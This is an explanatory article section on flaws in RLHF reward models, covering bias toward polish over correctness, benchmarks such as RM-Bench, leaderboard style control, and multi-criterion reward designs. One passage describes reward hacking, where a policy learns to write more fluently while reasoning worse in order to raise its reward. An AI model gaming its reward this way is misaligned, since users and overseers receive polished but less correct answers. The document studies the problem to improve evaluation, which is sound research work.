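Ge and colleagues use this limit in their construction. Three answers have the feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of raters rank them in this order and a minority in reverse, in proportions that make the fitted reward depend mainly on the first feature. Each answer then gets a near-copy. The copy of the last answer loses a tiny amount on the first feature and gains an even smaller amount on the second. Everyone prefers this copy to the original. The minority prefer it because they dislike the first feature, and the majority because they care so much about the second. The copies are too close to the originals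 to change the fit noticeably, so the reward still depends mainly on the first feature and ranks this copy below the original.

The published proof gives the majority equal weights on both features, which would not produce the required ranking. A larger weight on the second feature does produce it, and weights of 1 and 3 are enough if the copy gains half as much as it loses. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) also note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the error can be corrected and that the theorem stands.

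The voters in these results can be people or, as in Hollender and Kraiczy, the principles that an answer should follow. They can also be rating criteria. One answer could then be better than another on all four of logical correctness, steps, clarity and fluency and still earn a lower reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can still contradict a unanimous preference, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. They conjecture that this extends to transformers, the networks behind language models. Their counterexamples need more answers for more flexible models, rising from four for a weighted sum to eight for a polynomial of degree two.

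### Repairing the fit

Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that ranks answers from the top down without overruling any unanimous preference. For each place, it chooses the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, provided a weighted sum of features can produce the ranking while respecting those preferences. But the rule replaces the loss function that current training relies on.

Hollender and Kraiczy change the data rather than the loss. A linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount, and at least two raters have different weights. In the example with the polished answer, comparisons differed by a full point in fluency but only a tenth of a point in validity. Rescaling all the differences to the same length brings the sounder answer's score back almost level with the plain one's. Rescaling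 is easy, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons. If the differences vary in length, covering all directions evenly doesn't guarantee that the reward will respect unanimous preferences.

Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as they come and give each answer its own correction:

reward = weighted sum of features + correction for this answer

Their program finds the smallest total correction that puts the winner of every unanimous comparison ahead by a set margin. It does the same for majority preferences after dropping enough of them to break any cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A).

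A new answer has no correction, so only the weighted sum is any use once training begins. A second version of the program therefore also penalises comparisons that the weighted sum gets wrong by itself. The researchers tried it on 500 questions, for each of which five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. The table gives the share of preferences that each weighted sum reversed:

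| Preferences | Bradley-Terry fit | Second version of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The Bradley-Terry figures suggest that a linear reward occasionally disagrees with unanimous raters in practice. The improvement is harder to judge, because the researchers counted errors on the same preferences they used for fitting. With 768 features and 2,000 answers, the program could easily have overfitted to this particular set.

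These repairs also don't correct errors that the raters share. Following the majority would put B ahead when 60 per cent are logic raters, however decisive the others are, and would put A ahead when 60 per cent are style raters. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the majority should always win, and their repair doesn't guarantee that it does. Under majority rule, if one group's share rises from just under half to just over, the reward would switch completely from the other group's weights to its own, and a developer might prefer a gradual change.

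### When the reward model can't see a criterion

Even if all raters share the same sensible weights, the reward can be wrong. Their verdicts may depend on something the reward model can't detect, such as whether a step is valid. The model then has to predict the verdicts from the features it can detect, which may be correlated with the missing one.

Take only logic raters, and answers that differ only in logical correctness L and fluency F. The raters' value for an answer is

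value = w_L × L + w_F × F

Suppose that more fluent answers also tend to be more correct, so that

L = a + s × F + u

where a is a constant, s is the slope of correctness on fluency and u is the part of correctness unrelated to fluency. Putting this expression into the first formula gives

value = w_L × a + (w_F + w_L × s) × F + w_L × u

The model can't see u, so a linear fit gives fluency a weight of w_F + w_L × s. With the logic raters' weights of 0.15 for fluency and 0.4 for correctness, and a slope of 0.5, this is

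0.15 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35

The reward model gives fluency more than twice the weight that any rater does, and more than half of that weight is credit for correctness. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The formula is exact when the model learns from scores. When it learns from comparisons, s refers to differences between the paired answers, and the unseen u acts as extra noise that slightly shrinks the weight. If u has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across pairs, the weight falls from 0.35 to about 0.33.

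A model that can partly judge validity makes a smaller error. Let q be the share of the variation in its readings, among equally fluent answers, that reflects real differences in validity. Fluency then gets a weight of w_F + w_L × s × (1 − q), and validity gets w_L × q. With q = 0.5, fluency gets a weight of 0.25 and validity only 0.2. More raters or more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error comes from the model's limited ability to detect validity.

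The inflated weight does little harm while the correlation holds, because more fluent answers are more correct on average and the reward predicts verdicts about as well as it can. It goes wrong on exceptions such as A and B. On these two criteria, logic raters favour B by 0.9, but a reward of 0.35 per point of fluency scores A higher by 0.7.

Training a policy on the reward can make the exceptions common, since the policy may learn to write more fluently without reasoning better. If it gains two points of fluency and loses one point of correctness, the reward rises by 0.7 while the value to the raters falls by 0.1. The slope of 0.5 no longer holds in the new answers, but the reward model keeps the weight of 0.35 that it learned from the old ones. This is reward hacking, a risk that *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) traces to preference data that cover only some of the answers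 a policy might write.

Developers can collect new comparisons from the trained policy and refit the reward model. With a slope of zero, the weight of fluency would return to 0.15. They can also remove the correlation beforehand by adding pairs in which fluency and correctness vary independently, for instance by rewriting sound and flawed arguments in both good and clumsy prose. This corrects the weight of fluency, but a reward model that can't detect validity will still score a flawed argument as high as a sound one that reads equally well.

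## Testing whether a reward model prefers polish to correctness

Anyone who can run a reward model can test whether it gives too much weight to polish, even without seeing its training data. The tester writes pairs of answers that differ in only one quality and checks which answer in each pair gets the higher reward. A and B alone won't do, because they differ in both correctness and polish. If A scores higher, the model may overvalue good prose, or it may simply fail to notice the error. To separate the two effects, the tester rewrites each answer in the style of the other (the rewards are made up):

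| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Suppose the route is 120 km long. The train needs two hours for the first half and one for the second, so its average speed is 40 km/h." Reward: 3.0 | B: "120 km say, 2 h plus 1 h, so 40." Reward: 1.0 |
| Wrong | A: the mean of 30 and 60 is 45, in well-written sentences. Reward: 2.4 | "30 and 60, mean 45." Reward: 0.8 |

Polish raises the reward by 2.0 for the right answer and 1.6 for the wrong one, an average of 1.8. Correctness raises it by 0.6 in polished prose and 0.2 in plain prose, an average of 0.4. A's lead over B is the difference between these averages, 1.4.

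There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and this model ranks three of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy of 75 per cent is misleading because it fails on the only pair in which the wrong answer has the better style.

The rewriting must change only the quality under test. The polished right answer above omits the division, as B does, because including it would also improve the reasoning steps. A language model that does the rewriting may leave traces of its own style. To control for this, the tester can have the model rewrite the answer twice, first adding the quality under test and then removing it, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both texts then carry the same traces.

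### Flattery, fluff and fog

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method to test five features of machine-written text: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had GPT-4o write a pair of answers to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions required expertise.

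They then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They measured skew (how often a model prefers the answer with more of the feature) and miscalibration (how often it disagrees with the human majority).

The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. The models preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs, and people in 20.9 per cent. The models chose the structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked structure about as much, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

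Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the majority of people, exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. A model that picked the jargon-heavy answer at random 47.5 per cent of the time would disagree with people on about 49 per cent of pairs, so the reward models matched people's choices on jargon no better than chance. The study needed to measure both miscalibration and how often the models chose each kind of answer, because models can choose a feature as often as people do but in different pairs. For sycophancy, the models chose the flattering answer roughly as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on about 40 per cent of pairs.

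The human majority is a weak standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. For length this rate was 71.9 per cent, which implies that only about one verdict in six was unanimous, fewer than the one in four expected if three people chose at random. A model that disagrees with the majority on a particular pair may therefore not be wrong, although the overall human preference for shorter answers is still informative.

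### How much comes from the training data

To find the source of the skew, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work which found that the longer answer wins 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this imbalance.

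The models' preference for structure was also much stronger than the imbalance in the data. For jargon, they chose the technical answer slightly less often than it was preferred in the training data, and the gap between the training data and the people in the experiment was larger. This fits the omitted-variable bias described earlier. In ordinary answers, jargon often accompanies expertise, so a reward model can learn to treat it as a sign of expertise. In the test pairs, jargon appears without extra expertise, and people mostly dislike it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the gap, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

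Across all five features, the amount of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the test pairs and at 0.36 with the reward models' choices.

### Repairing the reward model with new pairs

The researchers then tried to correct the models with extra training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The original winner stayed the winner. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples added for structure and jargon. The changes, in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were:

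| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but it clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. One model trained on the length, jargon and vagueness pairs together still chose the longer answer 45.2 per cent of the time, well above the human figure.

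The results may be mixed because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, which teaches the model to penalise it rather than ignore it. That helps with vagueness, which people rarely want, but structure needed no correction. For the train problem, the equivalent would be to add pairs in which B beats A but none in which the polished right answer beats the plain wrong one. The researchers also used the same kind of GPT-4o rewriting for the training and test pairs, so the fix may work less well on text from other sources.

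### RM-Bench: style for and against the right answer

None of these five tests includes a wrong answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests style and correctness together. In its opening example, a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gives 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

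RM-Bench has about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o usually wrote both answers. It then produced each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Each prompt therefore gives nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, divided equally into "easy", "normal" and "hard". The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairings, the styles match in the normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the hard ones.

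Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model of 2024 by average score, ranked 89.0 per cent of easy pairs correctly but only 46.6 per cent of hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. On hard mathematics pairs, it ranked 28.4 per cent correctly. Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested scored at least 20 points higher on normal pairs than on hard ones.

A rough calculation puts correctness and style on the same scale. Suppose that the right answer's lead in reward follows a normal distribution with the same spread in all three groups, and that style adds a fixed amount in easy pairs and subtracts it in hard ones. The accuracies then give the average value of each, in standard deviations:

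| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Value of correctness | Value of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.50 | 0.23 |

For the 2024 model, a more elaborate style was worth about as much as being right.

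*Patterning in Practice*, the source of the two Gemma models, estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change performance on easy, normal and hard pairs. The researchers then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones. Style counted for about two thirds less in the retrained model's scores, but the model got no better at recognising correct answers, and its overall accuracy barely changed (66.9 per cent before, 66.4 after). The researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the gain on hard pairs wasn't measured on an independent test.

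### The newest scores

Better training data has raised scores much further. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators checked a small part, looking up factual claims with a search engine and running code, and language models extended their judgments to the rest. A reward model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on this data with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss averaged 82.6 per cent on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best model in the original study.

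*Skill-RM* (2026) lists more recent averages for RM-Bench and a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2. Skill-RM has a general language model judge answers by following a stored evaluation procedure:

| Model | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 78.2 |

These averages combine easy and hard pairs, but they still set a lower limit on accuracy on the hard ones. RM-Bench's overall score is the mean of the three accuracies, so a model that scores 92.8 per cent overall must get at least 78.4 per cent of hard pairs right, even if it made no mistakes on the others. For Skill-RM the limit is 74.5 per cent. The best reward models therefore no longer do worse than chance when style favours the wrong answer, though the ordinary Gemma model, trained in 2026 on older data, still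 does.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made *RewardBench 2* harder in a different way, by having a reward model pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing earns 25 per cent instead of 50. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. About 70 per cent are previously unpublished questions from real users. The benchmark doesn't vary style systematically, so its scores don't measure how often style misleads a model.

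Its questions with several right answers test something related. If the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the two right ones. The made-up model at the start of this section would fail a similar check, because its scores for two right answers differ by 2.0, while correctness adds at most 0.6.

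RM-Bench also does not test some conflicts between criteria. It checks mathematics by the final answer, so answer C, which reaches 40 km/h with an unexplained correction, would be marked correct. Its styles differ only in length and formatting. Neither RM-Bench nor *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* varies how sure an answer sounds, which is what misled Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers.

### Evidence that style isn't everything

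In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward models they tested respond to meaning rather than surface style. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions about topics such as lifestyle or culture. One answer in each pair addresses what a particular user wanted to know, and the other deliberately avoids it. The researchers had a language model paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. This changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points.

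The researchers also trained simple classifiers to find the preferred answer from style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and another used five measures, including length and punctuation. The classifiers were 61 to 65 per cent accurate, which the researchers consider too low for style to explain the results.

The paraphrase test is reasonable evidence that these models don't depend on particular wording. But a paraphrase can keep an answer's length, layout and tone, and overall accuracy can stay the same even if some individual choices change. The classifier test is weaker evidence. Style alone identified the preferred answer about as well as the reward models, which were between 60 and 68 per cent accurate, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own data. The classifiers also predicted the benchmark's preference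 labels rather than the reward models' choices, so testing whether style can reproduce those choices would require training classifiers on them. The study also concerns personal preference, and both answers in a pair were usually accurate, so it provides little evidence about a conflict between polish and correctness.

### Public leaderboards

Public rankings of chatbots have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to estimate a single strength score for each chatbot. A chatbot can therefore climb by being right more often or by writing in a way that voters like.

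In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a correction called style control in a post on the site's blog, *Does Style Matter?*. They added the difference in style between the two answers to the regression:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of X − strength of Y + b × style difference)))

The full version has a separate coefficient b for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The style difference is relative, so for length it is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum.

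Suppose X beats Y in 60 per cent of votes and its answers are always twice as long. The log-odds of winning are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 and the length difference is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.33. If the length coefficient b is 0.9, length accounts for 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.30 of the 0.41. The remaining 0.11 means X would win about 53 per cent of votes against Y if their answers were equally long. The regression can't estimate b from the votes on X and Y alone, because X's answers are always twice as long. It uses votes on all the models on the site, whose answers vary in length.

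Length mattered far more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true order of quality. If longer answers also contain more useful information, the correction removes credit they deserve. It also can't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone.

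A dispute in April 2025 showed what developers could gain by tuning a model for Arena. When Meta released Llama 4, it reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which ranked second. Meta noted in the announcement that this version was optimised for conversation. It was different from the version people could download.

LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that others could read the answers, and said style and tone had been an important factor. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on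 test sets.

The drop from 2nd to 32nd shows how far a ranking based on votes can misrepresent a model people can actually use. The drop doesn't measure the effect of style alone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

### Why a benchmark score doesn't predict training

A benchmark tests how a reward model ranks existing answers. In training, the policy writes new answers and learns from those that score highest, so a rare mistake by the reward model can become important. Suppose one answer in 200 is wrong but gets a higher reward than any right answer. A test with a few hundred pairs would barely show this. If the policy writes 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward, it has an 8 per cent chance of keeping such a wrong answer. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 99 per cent.

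Benchmarks can predict how well a reward model chooses from a small number of answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The quality of the chosen answers correlated with the models' RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models, and those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor ones because they were built on a different base model from the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

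RM-Bench compared four reward models trained on different data. The models that did better on hard chat pairs produced policies whose performance depended less on length and formatting. With only four models, this evidence about style is suggestive at best.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the least accurate of six reward models produced the second-best policy, and training with two of the others made the policy worse. The policy was very small, and the researchers trained it without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training could therefore push it toward whatever answers each reward model overrated, and a benchmark made of another model's answers may contain few such answers.

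## Scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores

A reward model can have one output for each criterion instead of a single score. Developers then combine the outputs with a rule they can inspect and change.

### Predicting the raters' scores

The reward models built on HelpSteer2 in 2024 are a simple example. Wang and colleagues kept the usual design but gave the model five outputs, one for each attribute on the HelpSteer form. They trained it to minimise

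loss = sum of (predicted score − raters' score)²

A prediction of 3 for correctness adds 4 to the squared-error loss if the raters gave a 1. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss ties the outputs to a fixed scale, so Wang and colleagues treat an answer scored 4 on one question as better than an answer scored 2 on another. They also argue that a model with a separate verbosity output is less likely to give an answer a higher quality score just because it is long.

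To train a policy, they still needed one number, for which they used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity have no weight. Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated the better answers from the worse ones in RewardBench. The trade-off between the criteria therefore depends on RewardBench's labels, so a high score on RewardBench is not independent evidence that the trade-off is right.

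The individual weights also matter less than they appear to. Raters' scores for helpfulness and correctness rise and fall almost together, so moving weight from one to the other would change few rankings. The formula roughly treats the two as one broad quality with a weight of 1.45, and gives coherence 0.45. If answer A gets 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and answer B gets 4 and 2, these two terms add up to 2.6 for A and 4.1 for B. A would have to score about 2.3 points higher than B on helpfulness to match B's total.

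### Weights that depend on the question

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) considered fixed weights too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a question invites a dangerous answer but hardly matters in a mathematics problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 outputs trained on ratings from eight datasets. A small additional network takes only the question and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the outputs.

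The researchers trained the outputs on ratings but used comparisons to train the small network that sets the weights. They froze the rest of the model and adjusted this network until the weighted sum best predicted which answers had won in ten preference datasets. The weights can therefore reproduce trade-offs that raters made in their overall verdicts. If raters often chose answers like A on mathematics questions, the network would learn to give more weight to outputs that favour A. A developer could at least notice this by looking at the weights.

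Most of the 19 outputs also rose with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative can't cancel this out. The researchers therefore corrected each output before combining them:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each output has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. With λ = 0.3, a helpfulness score of 3 becomes 2.7 if the verbosity score is 1 and 1.8 if it is 4. The deduction is the same whether the extra length is padding or a necessary derivation.

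ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. On reasoning pairs, its accuracy was 97.3 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent for the Bradley-Terry model. These gains may not come from the separate outputs alone, since ArmoRM also learned from ratings that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model doesn't use.

Anyone who uses ArmoRM can replace its learned weights. An experiment in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used pairs of ArmoRM's outputs, from a list that includes honesty and safety, and weighted the two outputs in each pair equally.

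### Marking passages and removing length

Feedback can also be divided by passage. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) points out that people find it hard to compare long answers that contain several kinds of fault, and that a single reward for a long text provides little information for training. It proposes collecting feedback on which part of an answer has which problem. In A, a rater would mark the claim that the average speed is the mean of 30 and 60, and leave the well-written sentences around it unmarked. Rewards for reasoning steps also apply to separate parts of an answer, but feedback by passage lets a rater mark an irrelevant paragraph or a false aside as well.

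Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, added an output in order to discard it later. Their reward model has one output for quality and one for length, and training fits the sum of the two to ordinary comparisons. An extra penalty keeps them apart:

penalty = |correlation of quality output with length| − correlation of length output with length

The penalty is lowest when the quality output is uncorrelated with length and the length output is perfectly correlated with length. Raters' preference for long answers should then mainly affect the length output, which the researchers drop before training the policy. They report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. They also tried deducting a fixed amount per token (a word or part of a word) from an ordinary reward, but this helped less.

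This method needs a way to measure the unwanted quality, which is easy for length but not for a confident tone. Chen and colleagues note that they need a training signal for every output except one, because a model can't reliably separate several qualities without any labels. Removing the effect of length would leave the parts of A's appeal that come from its tone and fluency.

### Learning from comparisons and ratings together

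Detailed ratings are harder to collect than comparisons, so models trained only on ratings often have too little data. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model, SMORM, on both. It has one output for overall preference and others for the separate criteria, all calculated from the same internal representation of the answer. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons plus the squared error on ratings. The comparisons and ratings can cover different questions.

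Joint training made the average of the criteria outputs more accurate on both benchmarks:

| Base model and source of ratings | RewardBench, ratings only | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings only | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
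| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 50 on RM-Bench, so models trained on ratings alone had learned very little about telling right answers from wrong ones. The overall output also improved, from 68.2 to 72.8 on RewardBench for Gemma with the larger set of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also say that their 7-billion-parameter model outperforms a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The margin was only 0.2 points (89.0 against 88.8), and the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 comparisons.

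To test robustness, the researchers used questions from a different collection than the one on which they had trained the reward models. They trained policies by reinforcement learning and, separately, had each reward model pick the best of up to 405 answers. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. With Gemma 2B, the results were:

| Reward model | Gold score in reinforcement learning | Gold score when picking the best answer |
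|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| Separate models for comparisons and ratings, averaged | Rose steadily | Worse than comparisons alone |
| SMORM | Rose, higher than the others | Rose, higher than the others |

For this test, the researchers kept only ratings of answers that also appeared in the comparisons. SMORM therefore had extra labels but no extra text, so the experiment isolates the effect of the labels fairly well. When the researchers repeated it with the larger Mistral model, an ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking either, although SMORM still did better.

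SMORM's overall output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the criteria outputs. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to predict the criteria, and little of it from combining the scores afterwards. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. Under certain assumptions, including that the two kinds of label broadly agree,

average criterion score ≥ c × overall score − ε

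where c and ε are constants. A high overall score then guarantees a reasonable average, but not a reasonable score on each criterion. A and B have the same average, so the guarantee treats them alike.

The researchers also suggest that scoring several criteria forces a policy to balance them. A plain average doesn't, because a point of fluency raises it as much as a point of correctness. If the average includes all five HelpSteer2 attributes, as their description implies, a point of verbosity raises it just as much. The gold model is another limitation because it was also trained on preferences. If it overvalues polish, extra polish would count as an improvement in the experiment.

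### When separate outputs measure the same thing

A reward model with four outputs doesn't necessarily measure four different things. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares two evaluators of grammar correction, the task of repairing a faulty sentence without changing its meaning. Both evaluators, SOME from 2020 and the researchers' own SURE, score grammaticality, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning.

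Across a dozen or so correction systems, those with high average fluency scores from SOME nearly always had low average faithfulness scores. SURE's average fluency and faithfulness scores were almost independent. In both evaluators, average grammaticality and fluency scores were almost perfectly correlated. Averaged by system, SOME's three scores therefore amounted to little more than one measurement, and SURE's to about two.

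SURE's training data may explain this. Three judge models compared 2,400 pairs of corrections, overall and on each criterion. The correction that won overall also won on grammaticality in 2,367 pairs, on fluency in 2,179 and on faithfulness in 1,264. The grammaticality labels therefore almost always match the overall verdict, and a model can't learn to distinguish two criteria whose labels hardly ever differ in its data. This is another reason to add pairs in which logical correctness and fluency vary independently.

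Independence does not show that an output is accurate either, since random numbers would be independent of everything. On a dataset that Ryu and colleagues had not used for training, SURE's faithfulness output agreed with human scores on only 53.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. SOME, which had trained on that dataset, reached 84.1 per cent. For pairs with a clear difference in the human scores, SURE reached 73.4 per cent and SOME 98.8 per cent. SOME's opposing scores may also be partly right, because a system that rewrites sentences freely may well make them more fluent and less faithful.

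A sensible rule for combining the scores can still select the wrong answer if one of the outputs measures the wrong thing. Suppose the "logic" output is really 30 per cent logical correctness and 70 per cent fluency. It returns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 for A and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6 for B. A developer who rejects every answer below 3 on this output would keep A, which is wrong, and reject B, which is right.

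### Five ways to combine the scores

Even with accurate scores, the rule for combining them determines which answer earns the higher reward. The table applies five rules to A, with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 4, and B, with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 2:

| Rule | A | B | What makes up for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 11 | The same number of points on any other criterion |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
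| Product | 32 | 48 | A proportional gain elsewhere, unless the score is 0 |
| Pass mark of 3 for logical correctness | Rejected | Accepted | Nothing, if the low score is for logical correctness |
| Summed log-sigmoid | −2.26 | −1.83 | Gains elsewhere, which must be larger the lower the score |

Adding the scores counts a point equally on every criterion and at every level. Weights can make a point on one criterion count more than a point on another, but within each criterion a rise from 0 to 1 still counts as much as a rise from 3 to 4.

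Taking the minimum counts only the weakest criterion, so a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a low score on another. Better prose would not raise A's combined score, nor would more complete steps raise B's. Answer C, which scores 1 for logical correctness, 2 for steps and 3 each for clarity and fluency, ties with A even though A is better written.

With the product, doubling one score makes up for halving another, and a single zero makes the total zero. The ranking can therefore depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 4, an answer with scores of 0, 4, 4 and 4 gets 0 and ranks below an answer with four scores of 1, which gets 1. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, each score rises by 1, so the same answers get 125 and 16 and their order reverses.

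A pass mark prevents compensation only on the criteria it applies to. It also doesn't rank the answers that pass, so developers have to combine it with another rule. A pass mark of 3 on all four criteria would reject both A and B.

The log-sigmoid rule lies between the sum and the minimum. It gives each score s the value

log(1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 2))))

and adds up the values. The fraction inside the logarithm is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. It can be read as the chance that a reader finds the answer acceptable on that criterion, with a score of 2 meaning an even chance. If the chances are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is acceptable on all four criteria, which is 10 per cent for A and 16 per cent for B. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.81 to the total, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.19. Points therefore count most where an answer is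 weakest.

B beats A under the last four rules, but only the pass mark puts logical correctness first. The minimum, the product and the log-sigmoid treat all criteria alike, and B wins under them because its lowest score is higher than A's. If B scored 0 for clarity, A would win under all three, but the pass mark would still accept B and reject A.

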